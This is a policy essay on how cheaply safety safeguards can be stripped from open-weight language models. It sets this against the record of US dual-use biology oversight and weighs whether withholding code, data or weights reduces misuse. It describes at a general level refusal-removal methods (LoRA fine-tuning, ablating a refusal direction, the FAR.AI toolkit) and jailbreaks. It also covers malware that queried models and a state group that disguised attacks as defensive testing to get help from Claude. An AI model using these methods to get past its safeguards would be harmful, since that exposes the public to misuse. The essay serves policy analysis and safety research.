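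Models of that period already did very well on written tests. In OpenAI's study, gpt-oss beat experts on long written questions about biological threats once it stopped refusing. The trial suggests that such scores exaggerate how much a model helps a beginner in a laboratory. Laboratory work requires people to handle materials correctly, notice when something has gone wrong, and ask the right question about it, and FAR.AI's formula does not account for these skills.

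The trial doesn't rule out that models help. So few people in either group finished that even if language models had doubled the completion rate, the result would probably not have been statistically significant. The participants were also novices, and a trained biologist might get more from the same answers. The trial used models from mid-2025. Newer ones could help more, and people have since had another year to learn how to use them.

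The difference between answering questions about an attack and carrying one out is much smaller in cybersecurity than in biology. A model with access to a computer can carry out a cyberattack itself, as GLM-5.3 did in the browser test, and the researcher needed less than an hour. A safety gap measured on hacking tasks therefore reflects real danger better than one measured on biology questions, if the tasks require the model to complete an attack. Multiple-choice questions about hacking, such as those in the WMDP test, don't have this advantage.

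### Crimes and demonstrations

Controlled tests show what a model could do for a criminal, but they can't replace evidence of actual crimes. It is very hard to find confirmed cases in which a language model stripped of its safeguards made an attack possible. Most cited cases involve a demonstration, a different kind of model, or a model whose safeguards nobody had removed.

In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, PromptLock, which used the smaller version of gpt-oss to write its attack code. Researchers at New York University then recognised it as their own laboratory prototype. No criminal had used it, and the researchers hadn't needed to remove the model's safeguards.

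A month earlier, Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported a real attack that used malware, now known as LameHug, which sent requests to an open Qwen model hosted through Hugging Face and ran the commands it got back. The team linked the malware with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. The attackers used the ordinary version of the model, with its safeguards intact. They asked for routine commands, such as ones that list files or describe a computer, and there is no reason for a model to refuse those.

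Criminals have also bought models that don't refuse. In 2023 a seller advertised WormGPT on hacking forums as a chatbot without limits. It was reportedly based on GPT-J, an open model from 2021 that had no safety training, so the seller had no safeguards to remove. The sales show demand for such models, but the published reports describe what WormGPT could write and don't connect it to particular victims.

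Soon after GLM-5.2's release, people on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get it to help with hacking, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. Roye Bass, an analyst at the security company Halcyon, told Axios that attackers could now run the model themselves instead of buying malicious chatbots from other criminals. But Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security, who described the forum discussions, said that much of the AI-generated malware found so far "just [isn't] that good" and that attackers lack the skill to use these models on a large scale. Baker said this in June, before GLM-5.3, which takes less skill to use.

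The clearest documented harm from open models involves images. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove online child sexual abuse material, searched a single dark-web forum and found almost 3,000 AI-generated images that broke UK law. It reported that offenders could make such images on their own computers with open-source software. These findings support the laws against image tools described earlier, but they are weak evidence of how dangerous a language model is when it answers questions about viruses or software flaws.

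Few cases involving language models stripped of their safeguards have been confirmed, but this is only weak evidence that such cases are rare. Companies with closed models can detect misuse on their own servers. In September 2025, Anthropic found that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations by disguising the work as defensive testing. If an attacker ran a stripped model on a private computer, investigators would usually have to seize the machine to find out. They would then have to work out whether the attacker could have committed the crime without the model.

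## What oversight of dual-use biology has achieved, and whether it transfers to software

Biologists have worked under some form of dual-use oversight for about twenty years, and they too have argued over a danger with very few confirmed cases. People who propose "dual-use research of concern" (DURC) rules for AI have the American system in mind, so its record matters to the dispute over alignment tools. Since 2012 the US government has issued five main policies and twice suspended funding while it wrote the next one.

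### The Fink Report and the H5N1 papers

In 2001, Australian scientists looking for a way to control mice reported making a strain of mousepox that could defeat vaccines. *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, describes the resulting fear that terrorists might use similar techniques on smallpox.

The Fink Report of 2004 recommended mainly self-regulation. It named seven kinds of experiment that scientists should take to a local review committee before starting, and it called for a national board to advise on hard cases. The government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity that year, but the board had no power to stop an experiment or a paper.

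Oversight of dual-use biology faced its hardest case in 2011. Two teams funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), one led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Ferrets catch flu much as people do. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) puts the estimated death rate among people who caught H5N1 at about 60%, although the virus hardly ever passed between people. Supporters said the experiments showed which mutations to watch for in nature. Critics feared a laboratory accident, or that someone would use the papers as instructions.

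Both teams had already finished the work and submitted it to *Science* and *Nature*, so the board could advise only on publication. In December 2011 it recommended that the journals print the conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. Officials began looking for a way to give the full text to scientists and health agencies that needed it. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to stop such experiments for 60 days, but that the halt lasted about a year.

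The advice to redact lasted about three months. Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 preferred full publication after a delay, and nobody had found a practical way to share the missing details only with selected people. The teams also revised their papers, and Fouchier made clear that his virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air. In March the board voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 votes to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. The Dutch government still insisted that Fouchier get an export licence before sending his revised paper abroad, which he applied for under protest and received. *Nature* printed Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* printed Fouchier's in June.

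A board that first sees a project when the paper is ready has few good options, because the altered virus already exists and colleagues have often heard the results at conferences. Later policies therefore moved the main decision earlier, to when an agency decides whether to fund the work.

### Policies from 2012 to 2025

The government issued its first DURC policy in March 2012, while the board was reconsidering its advice. Agencies had to review the research they funded for projects that used any of 15 listed agents and toxins and might produce any of seven listed effects, such as making a vaccine ineffective. A 2014 policy gave universities and other institutions a similar duty and required each to set up a review committee. Researchers whose projects qualified had to write a plan for reducing the risk. Neither policy covered experiments on unlisted viruses, however dangerous the results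 might be.

In October 2014 the government stopped funding some gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger ability. The pause covered experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to catch. It came after the H5N1 dispute and a series of unrelated safety lapses at federal laboratories. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) describes two of them. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent another laboratory live anthrax that they believed was dead, and researchers at the Food and Drug Administration found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a cold room. NIH identified 21 projects that included the paused experiments and later exempted ten of them.

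The pause ended in December 2017 with a framework from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department. It covered proposals "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, meaning one that scientists had made deadlier or easier to spread. The funding agency had to identify such proposals and refer them to a group of HHS officials, who judged them against eight criteria, including whether the benefits justified the risks, whether the institution could do the work safely, and whether a less risky method could answer the same question equally well. The group advised the agency, which did not have to follow the advice. According to the Congressional Research Service, no other department set up a review of this kind.

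In May 2024 the White House combined the DURC rules and the pandemic-pathogen rules in one policy. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) says the new policy required special review for more experiments than before, though fewer than an earlier proposal would have covered. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, gave the policy an A minus. He told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was clearer than the old guidance, but that he was disappointed the public would get few details about risky projects.

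Institutions had a year to prepare for the new policy but never had to follow it. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace it. The replacement came more than ten months after that deadline. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), the order also required the office to write guidance for suspending federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that some researchers welcomed the order, while several experts thought its vague wording could stop valuable, low-risk studies.

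### The policy of July 2026

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) replaced all earlier policies and dropped the list of 15 agents. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the change as a move from a list of pathogens to the potential consequences of the research.

A project on any biological agent now qualifies if it could seriously harm society by producing one of seven outcomes, which range from making an agent more harmful to re-creating an extinct one. The outcomes closely follow the biosecurity board's seven categories from 2007, which Grinbaum and Adomaitis adapted for AI.

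The government will not fund research that seeks or achieves such an outcome, or that runs a substantial risk of producing it. If a project only "could potentially" do so, it may still receive money after review.

The researcher must first state in writing whether a proposal falls into either group. If it may, the researcher and a committee of at least five people at the institution write an initial analysis of the risks and benefits. If the agency is considering the project for funding, they add a full assessment and a plan to keep the work from becoming dangerous. A single independent body for the whole government then makes a recommendation, with a target of 90 days, or 30 for public-health emergencies and matters critical to national security. Once the project is funded, the researcher must keep checking whether the work falls into either group and, if it may, stop immediately and tell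 the agency within 24 hours.

Each year, the independent body may also audit up to 25% of negative attestations, in which researchers state that a project does not qualify. At the maximum rate, someone who filed one false statement a year for three years would have a 58% chance of facing at least one audit ($1 - 0.75^3$), and an audit could still miss the problem. Violators can lose their current funding immediately and their eligibility for federal life-sciences money for up to five years. Institutions must also accept that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay them, so a false statement could lead to a fraud claim.

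The policy mostly excludes software. It doesn't prohibit purely computational research, including developing models and software and using them to design new biological agents, unless an "entity of concern" is involved, such as a foreign institution on a government list. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make a dangerous agent designed on a computer. The White House will have a group of agencies monitor developments where AI and biology meet. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) contrasts this with a ban on funding biological research that uses AI. TRL would fall outside the policy even without the exception for computational research, because the policy covers only the life sciences.

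### What the reviews changed

HHS reviewed four projects under the 2017 framework in about seven years. ASPR, the HHS agency that coordinated the reviews, published the results on its *Research Reviews* page.

| Year of referral | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | How H7N9 bird flu could spread through the air | Funded with changes |
| 2018 | How bird flu viruses spread among mammals | Funded with changes |
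| 2019 | A network of influenza research centres | Enhanced-pathogen work not funded; the rest went ahead |
| 2024 | Not public | Nothing funded |

The first two projects came from Fouchier's and Kawaoka's laboratories. The 2014 pause had stopped the riskier experiments in both, and NIH did not release the money for them until 2019, more than four years later. In the meantime, the teams spent the funds on other research.

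The framework changed or stopped part of every project that reached it, but very few did. GAO reports that NIH supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving agents on the DURC list. Most of those didn't involve making a pathogen more dangerous, so comparing that number with the four reviews doesn't show how often risky projects went unreviewed. The count of four also excludes proposals that were changed before they reached HHS. When a committee at NIH's infectious-disease institute found that a proposal would need the HHS review, the researcher could avoid it by removing the risky part. Nobody has published how often that happened.

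HHS could review only what its agencies referred, and it never defined "reasonably anticipated". One expert told GAO that the phrase could mean more likely than not, but that others might take it to mean certain. HHS also kept the reviewers' names and qualifications secret, partly because staff had received threats. By December 2025 it had not carried out GAO's 2023 recommendations on either point.

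The secrecy makes even the short record hard to interpret. In 2023 GAO wrote that the reviewers had found the third project acceptable with extra precautions, and that NIH then funded a revised version that used safer methods. ASPR now says the reviewers found the enhanced-pathogen work unacceptable as proposed. In both accounts NIH didn't fund that work, but the accounts differ on the reviewers' role in the decision.

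Disputes over which research the rules covered also continued. In 2022 scientists at Boston University combined parts of two strains of the COVID-19 virus without raising the study with NIH's infectious-disease institute. The university said the government had not directly funded the experiment and that it had not made the virus more dangerous. The institute promised to look into it anyway, and Gillum and Vogel (2022) took the controversy as a sign that agencies and universities were struggling to interpret the rules. An earlier NIH-funded project at the Wuhan Institute of Virology caused a similar dispute. NIH reportedly concluded that neither the 2014 pause nor the 2017 framework covered it, and critics still say that both should have.

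It is much harder to say whether oversight made anyone safer, because an accident it prevented would have left no trace. GAO reviewed the literature and found no illness or outbreak that had definitively resulted from this kind of research. One of the eight experts it interviewed blamed the COVID-19 pandemic on such research "beyond a reasonable doubt", and another thought a laboratory accident possible. The origin of the pandemic remains in dispute. Four of the experts said the research had helped produce vaccines or treatments, and four disagreed.

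How much oversight has hindered research is almost as uncertain. In Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024), virologists said that review was slow, opaque and restrictive, and that changing policies had delayed or discouraged even lower-risk studies of flu and coronaviruses. This is plausible, since a researcher who expects a long review may choose another subject, but nobody seems to have counted the abandoned studies.

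The 2026 policy is meant to fix several of these faults. The new review body must name its members and publish an annual report. The policy also says that research has "the potential" for an outcome if experts would expect that outcome with "non-trivial likelihood", not if they would consider it technically possible but highly unlikely. This is clearer than "reasonably anticipated", though experts could still disagree about what is trivial.

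Scientists doubt that the new line will be easier to apply. ASM (2026), a society of microbiologists, says the distinction between dangerous and potentially dangerous research is ambiguous and warns that the penalties are high. Lipsitch told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that the results could range from "too permissive to too restrictive". Brenna Doran, an infection-control consultant quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), asked what specific gap another committee would fill.

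The policy does not yet have a record that could settle the question. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gave mid-November 2026 as the planned start, and ASPR has posted no reviews under the policy. The suspension that began in 2025 continues until agencies issue their guidance and the review process is in place.

### Materials and skill

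In biology, regulators can control physical materials. The Congressional Research Service notes that no general federal law on laboratory safety carries enforceable penalties, with the partial exception of the Federal Select Agent Program. That program covers the possession, use and transfer of certain pathogens and toxins, and laboratories must register and undergo inspections. Anyone repeating the H5N1 experiments from the published papers would still need a sample of the virus, animals and a place to work.

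A person who wants to remove the safeguards from an open-weight model needs the weights and a computer. The weights of an unreleased model are the closest equivalent to a locked freezer of pathogens, because one company holds them and can refuse to hand them over. After release, a regulator has nothing similar to guard. Controlling access to computing power is a poor substitute because removing safeguards takes so little of it.

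The 2026 policy's exception for software makes sense in biology because a design on a computer can't infect anyone until somebody makes it, and the rules apply when a researcher plans to do so. Oversight of that physical step also helps with a stripped model that answers questions about viruses, since its user must still obtain materials and work with them. It doesn't help with hacking, because a model such as GLM-5.3 can build the attack itself, leaving no later step to inspect.

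Biological work also depends on tacit skill, which people learn by doing and can't fully write down, so a new laboratory with a published method must still learn the technique. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, yet its attempt to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 harmed nobody, partly because it used a vaccine strain. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, few novices finished the laboratory tasks, whether or not they had a language model.

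Oversight in biology benefits from the expertise that the techniques require, a barrier that alignment toolkits are built to remove. Published code carries out much of the technique itself. Dombrowski and colleagues needed real expertise to write software for the largest Llama model, but once somebody publishes such a program, the next user needs far less.

### Funding and the number of people involved

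Almost all the biology policies work through research grants, so private laboratories can escape them. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that the private sector does a quarter of US research on human pathogens. The 2026 policy goes somewhat further than its predecessors. Institutions that receive federal life-sciences money must also look for risky projects that others pay for and report them every year. Institutions with no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow the same procedures, but those that don't may lose the chance of future grants and contracts.

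Grant conditions would have little influence on alignment toolkits, because most of their maintainers don't depend on research grants. A condition in federal contracts might influence Nvidia, which sells to the government and is buying the company behind TRL, but it would not influence the developer of LLaMA-Factory or the Chinese project that maintains ms-swift. Grant conditions could still affect university researchers who publish new removal methods, and some removal tools build on academic work.

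To begin the 2014 pause, NIH's infectious-disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions. In software, the fairer comparison is with the projects that maintain popular toolkits, since the toolkits have far too many users to contact this way. There are perhaps a dozen such projects, and a regulator could write to all of them.

Biologists have to say what they intend to make. They can do so, and take responsibility for the result, because the laboratory that proposes an experiment also carries it out. But TRL's maintainers could say only that a user might train a model to refuse more requests or fewer.

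International coordination also looks easier in biology. A February 2026 GAO review found that guidance from Australia, Canada and China contained language comparable to most of the extra US precautions for high-risk agents and research. Laboratories in these countries may still follow different practices, but governments have no comparable set of shared precautions for software that removes AI safeguards, and China's draft controls exempt published code.

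### Copying

A virus can copy itself, but people still have to store it, ship it and keep it viable. Officials can count and destroy samples. If a funding agency suspends a project, the experiments usually stop, because the laboratory can't pay for staff, animals and containment. Both US suspensions relied on this. A pause on TRL would not have the same effect, because every existing copy would keep working.

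Information about biology spreads as easily as software, so the H5N1 papers are a closer parallel to a public toolkit than the virus itself is. Officials tried to give the details only to selected readers but couldn't arrange it, even with just two papers and both journals having agreed to wait. A scheme to share removal tools with approved security researchers would face the same difficulty with many more applicants. Its one advantage is that approved users could work with the tools on a company's server without receiving a copy.

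### Which parts could carry over

Biologists learned from the H5N1 experiments that review should come before the dangerous thing exists, and this lesson transfers well to models. A model developer has to choose its training data before pretraining, when dangerous biology is still easy to filter out. A reviewer who first sees the model a week before release can recommend only delay or refusal, much like the board that reviewed the H5N1 papers in 2011.

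Defining danger by outcome could also work for models, perhaps better than it does for viruses. A biosecurity committee has to predict what an experiment will produce, because running the experiment creates the hazard. A developer can remove the safeguards from its own unreleased model on a closed system and measure what the model then does, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A regulator could require each developer of a highly capable open-weight model to attest that it had done such tests, and an independent body could repeat them. There are few enough leading releases that this body could check all of them rather than a quarter. The 90-day limit would need to be shorter, since Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro only three months after K3.

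A regulator could require researchers who build purpose-built removal tools to consider safer ways of answering the same question, as the HHS criterion does for biology. A researcher who wants to show that a safeguard is weak can often publish the success rate without releasing a program that defeats it. The criterion is lenient on its own, because a trivial project can pass if no other method would work, so reviewers would also have to judge whether the answer was worth the risk.

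The penalties used in biology transfer poorly to software. The threat of losing grants for five years matters to a virologist but not to an anonymous programmer, so enforcement would depend on the sites that host the tool. Congress would also have to pass a law, because the biology policies mostly attach conditions to money that researchers choose to accept. A law requiring review before anyone could publish code would face the First Amendment objections described earlier.

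Deciding which tools the rules cover would also be difficult. A list of named removal tools would go out of date as soon as a developer renamed one, just as the list of 15 agents missed new viruses. A definition based on outcomes would avoid this, but it would again risk covering general toolkits. Biologists can usually narrow the question by looking at the particular experiment, whereas a regulator assessing a toolkit would have to look at each user's training data, which most users keep on their own machines.

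## Whether withholding or delaying publication reduces misuse

Developers of removal software can withhold or delay publication whether or not a regulator has any power over them. Delay reduces misuse most when few others could reproduce the work and defenders can fix something in the meantime. Ordinary safeguard removal no longer meets either condition, so withholding another version of a known method prevents very little misuse. Withholding a copy of a new model with its safeguards removed, or data that would teach a model dangerous skills, can still prevent some.

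### Who gains from a publication

A paper can help both people who want to misuse a technology and people who want to stop them. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out a way to judge which group gains more. It leaves aside the other benefits of open science, such as faster progress, so a paper that helps the first group more may still be worth publishing.

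Attackers gain nothing from a paper if they would have discovered the same thing themselves or learned it from other attackers. They also gain nothing if they can't understand it or lack the money and equipment to use it. The people who gain most are skilled enough to apply it but not to discover it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls into that zone depends on what the researcher releases. An original insight mostly helps experts who couldn't quite have reached it alone. Code helps people with less skill, because experts could rebuild it from the paper. Trained weights help people who couldn't afford the training.

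Publishing a paper helps defenders if they learn something new from it and more of them start working on a solution. A warning adds nothing if everyone already knows of the danger. Even a timely warning achieves little if no remedy exists, or if millions of people would each have to adopt the remedy.

Researchers often defend a risky paper by saying that another team would soon have published the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument and want researchers to ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If every team publishes because it expects the others to, no team holds anything back. But a lone researcher who follows this advice may give up the benefits of publishing even though a rival releases the same result a month later. The advice suits conferences and large laboratories better, because their decisions influence many others.

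### Software flaws, locks and safeguards

Security researchers who find a flaw in a program usually tell the company that makes it, give it time to fix the flaw, and then publish. Shevlane and Dafoe think this often helps defenders more than attackers. A company can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to most users. Attackers might well have found the flaw anyway, since finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery.

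Flaws in locks are slower and more expensive to repair than flaws in software. In 2003 a computer-security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. He acknowledged that the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system, which each building's owner would have had to do by hand. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, although he had followed the customs of computer security.

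Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse often resembles the case of the locks. Criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the phone exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no company can patch. Detection software helps only up to a point. Grover's developers filtered the fake news articles their model wrote through their own detector and found that those it missed were harder to catch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

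Whether it helps to warn a developer privately before publishing a weakness in its model's safeguards depends on who holds the weights. If the model is closed, the company can change it on its own servers for every customer, so private notice followed by publication makes sense. The developer of an open-weight model can't update the copies that people have downloaded, and has no reliable patch to send them. It can use the warning only when it trains its next model or decides whether to release one, while an attacker can use the details immediately.

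There is reason to be cautious about publishing the details of how to remove safeguards, but not about publishing the general fact that they can be removed cheaply. Legislators and companies need to know this before they rely on a model's refusals, while an attacker learns from it only that removal is worth trying.

### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI ran the best-known experiment in delayed publication in 2019, with its language model GPT-2. It announced the model in February but released only the smallest of four versions, which had 124 million parameters. The company feared that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email, and fill social media with automated abuse (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). It released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version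 in August, and the full 1.5-billion version in November.

During the nine months, OpenAI formed partnerships with four outside institutions, which studied questions such as how easily readers fall for machine-written disinformation and how extremists might use the model. It published samples of GPT-2's writing so that others could train detectors. It also monitored online forums known for disinformation and hate campaigns, where it found talk of misuse but no direct misuse. The talk had declined by mid-May, and the people involved seemed to know little about machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues attributed their interest to the publicity around the announcement. In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but conceded that it could not be aware of every threat.

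Others needed about six months to reproduce GPT-2. In August 2019 two master's students at Brown University published their own version of the full model to show that a malicious person could do the same and that partial publication was therefore futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, told Shevlane and Dafoe that delays in disclosing software flaws often last only about a month. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also replicated GPT-2 and intended to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. The Brown version was still public about three months before OpenAI finished its staged release.

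GPT-2 may have been too weak to be worth misusing. This seems a likelier explanation for the lack of visible misuse than the delay, since OpenAI still saw none after the Brown version became public. Skilled groups such as intelligence agencies could also have used it unnoticed. The episode is better evidence of how long a delay lasts than of how much harm it prevents.

Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded OpenAI's gradual release process but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, defended the process as a way to create a historical example for higher-stakes decisions later.

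Later developers found that staged release also requires good security. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service in 2022, but the weights leaked 12 days later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), which recounts this case, recommends planning against such leaks. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access, partly so that auditors could publish unflattering results without fear of losing access.

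Staged release suits models better than software that removes their safeguards. Small versions of GPT-2 were less capable than the full one, so OpenAI could watch how people used them before releasing larger ones. A removal program that works on a small open model may need little more than extra computing power to work on a larger one, so releasing it for small models first would provide much less protection.

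### What the Llama 2 researchers kept back

In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish reported removing nearly all refusals from Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200. They wanted to show that this was cheap without helping criminals repeat it.

To guard against misuse of their modified model, the researchers kept the weights within their group and took precautions against theft. They also withheld the dataset and exact methods to make their work harder to copy, but published the basic idea, the cost and the results. They judged that these details were enough to convince readers, and admitted that publishing them might still inspire imitators.

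Readers could understand the finding without the weights, so keeping them private took little away from the research. It also did little to prevent misuse, because other people publicly released versions of Llama 2 trained to help with every task, including malicious ones, while the project was under way. Lermen and colleagues tested some of these models, which refused slightly more often than their own but still answered the large majority of harmful prompts.

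The secrecy about methods soon lost most of its value too. Qi and colleagues published closely related results in the same month, and by 2024 Volkov estimated that removing safeguards took minutes. Secrecy also stopped outsiders from repeating the experiment exactly or testing a new defence against it. Withholding the methods was still sensible in 2023, because Lermen and colleagues could not know how quickly others would catch up, and they did publish the results that policymakers needed.

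### How a finding about refusal became removal software

The next case began with research into how models work rather than an attempt to break them. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that refusal in 13 open chat models depended on a small part of their internal activity. Other people soon used the finding to build public software for removing refusal.

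The software greatly reduced the skill required. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that removing safeguards used to take a senior employee at a leading AI laboratory, and that anyone can now do it on a laptop costing about $400. The number of models on Hugging Face stripped this way has risen tenfold since 2024, but part of that rise must come from the larger number of open models available, so it doesn't measure the effect of the paper or the software alone.

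Shevlane and Dafoe warned in 2020 that a paper without practical tools, though harder for less capable attackers to use, often prompts further work that makes the knowledge easier to apply. To prevent software that removes safeguards, Arditi and colleagues would therefore have had to withhold their finding, not just their code.

Withholding the finding might have delayed misuse, but it would also have kept the result from people trying to understand why safeguards fail. Others could have made the same discovery, because the experiments used models that anyone could download. Removal was already cheap before the paper appeared, but the later software let more people do it, including many who would never have read the research.

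Arditi later told Stokel-Walker that he feels torn, which is understandable. The finding has enabled both misuse and safety research, and nobody has counted how much of either.

### A measurement toolkit that removes safeguards

In July 2025, FAR.AI made the opposite choice from the Llama 2 team and published working removal code as part of its toolkit for measuring the safety gap. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, give four reasons for releasing it. The toolkit lets people quickly demonstrate how fragile a model's safeguards are and track how the gap changes as models grow. It combines removal and testing in one program, so different teams can measure the same thing in the same way. It should also push developers towards stronger safeguards.

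To support the last reason, they cite AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks on image-recognition systems, which they credit with spurring better defences in that field. Research on tamper resistance still lacks such a standard. The comparison is limited because a standard attack exposes bad defences but doesn't guarantee that anyone can build a good one, and Shevlane and Dafoe argue that the value of disclosure depends heavily on whether a remedy is possible.

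The toolkit probably gave attackers little they didn't already have. One of its two removal methods came from published research, and the other is ordinary fine-tuning. It mainly helps attackers by making large models easier to work with, since the team tested its training software on models of up to 70 billion parameters. Dombrowski and colleagues admit that two methods and small datasets may not reveal everything a model can do, so a reassuring result doesn't prove that a model is safe.

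FAR.AI had to include the removal code, because nobody can measure the safety gap without a model with its safeguards removed, but it could have given the code only to approved testers. Some researchers already restrict access to the details of jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to answer what it would normally refuse. *ADVERSA* (2026) reports the results of tests on closed models, but the exact prompts are available only on request. The models' makers got no advance warning, because the tricks were already well known. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) recommends publishing totals and reserving the detailed evidence for affected organisations and authorised reviewers. Benchmark designers have an extra reason for secrecy, since a developer could train a model to pass a test whose questions are public.

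Restricted access works well for a list of prompts that a few companies want to see, but less well for a toolkit meant for independent researchers everywhere, because someone has to decide who counts as a researcher. By 2025 the benefits of FAR.AI's open release probably outweighed the harm, mainly because attackers could already get similar code. The same decision would have been much harder to defend in 2022, when removing safeguards was far more expensive.

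### Publication norms

Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups, has tried to make such choices common practice. It issued six recommendations in a white paper. Researchers should disclose more about their work's risks and make it normal to discuss them. Research leaders should consider possible harm early in a project and praise staff who identify it. Conferences and journals should consider possible harm during peer review and set up a separate process for papers that seem risky.

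The coalition also describes options between full openness and silence. Researchers can delay a release until protections are ready, release the work in stages, or commit to a date in advance so that others have time to prepare. They can also wait for an event, such as news that another group is about to publish. The coalition presents these options as ways to make misuse less convenient and to buy time, although none of them keeps knowledge secret for good.

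Withholding or delaying publication can go wrong in several ways. A competitor might use one company's delay to launch a similar product without protections. A student might reconstruct a withheld system from the parts that its makers thought safe to publish. A company might cite responsible publication to protect its intellectual property. It can also be hard to know whom to notify, because although a software flaw can be reported to whoever maintains the software, nobody in particular is responsible for repairing the public's trust in video. Notification is easier for safeguard removal, because a researcher can at least identify the developer of the affected model.

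Leading machine-learning conferences have adopted a mild version of these ideas. NeurIPS began requiring authors to discuss the broader impact of their work in 2020 and later moved to a checklist. One checklist question, reproduced in *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026), is whether the paper describes safeguards for the responsible release of data or models with a high risk of misuse. Under the guidelines, such releases should come with protections such as usage rules, restricted access or safety filters. NeurIPS acknowledges that effective protection is hard and asks authors for a "best faith effort". ICML has required an impact statement since 2024, but it lets authors use a stock sentence saying that no particular consequence needs highlighting.

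These rules make authors think about misuse, but they would rarely stop the release of a removal tool. The NeurIPS question mentions data and models but not code, so an author could release a removal program without mentioning it in the answer. Researchers also commonly post a paper and its code online before peer review ends. A conference can still reject the paper, but like the board that reviewed the H5N1 papers, it acts after the work is done, and in this case the public may already have a copy.

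### Findings, datasets, code and weights

A researcher can publish some of a method and withhold the rest. Suppose 1,000 people would misuse a new open-weight model if it didn't refuse. The table uses invented figures to show how many of them could get a version without its safeguards, depending on what the researcher publishes and whether a public tool already works on the model.

| What the researcher publishes | No existing tool works | An existing tool works |
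|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 400 |
| The finding | 100 | 400 |
| The finding and the dataset | 150 | 400 |
| The finding, the dataset and working code | 400 | 400 |
| The modified weights | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Withholding the code keeps 250 people from getting a model without safeguards if no removal tool exists, but it stops nobody once an equivalent tool is public. Withholding the modified model's weights matters in both cases, because 600 people can download a finished model but can't run a removal tool.

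Withholding modified weights prevents misuse only until someone else uploads a copy with the safeguards stripped out. A stripped version of GLM-5.3 was on Hugging Face within about six weeks of the original's release, so a researcher who declined to publish another delayed access by a few weeks at most. But withholding the weights also does very little harm to science, since other researchers can check most claims from the code or test the model on the original team's servers. Researchers should rarely publish modified weights, even though withholding them achieves less than it once did.

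The table simplifies the case for withholding datasets, because their value depends on what they contain. A few dozen examples that teach a model to stop refusing are easy to replace, so withholding them now achieves almost nothing. Specialist data that could restore dangerous knowledge to a model trained on filtered data can be expensive to produce, and a removal tool can't replace it, so it may be the most useful thing to withhold for such a model.

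Withholding code still delays misuse when the code does something that public tools can't, such as removing safeguards from a very large model that ordinary software can't handle. The delay will be shorter than it was for GPT-2 if an AI coding assistant can write equivalent code. If the code only repeats what existing tools do, researchers may as well publish it when others need it to check their results.

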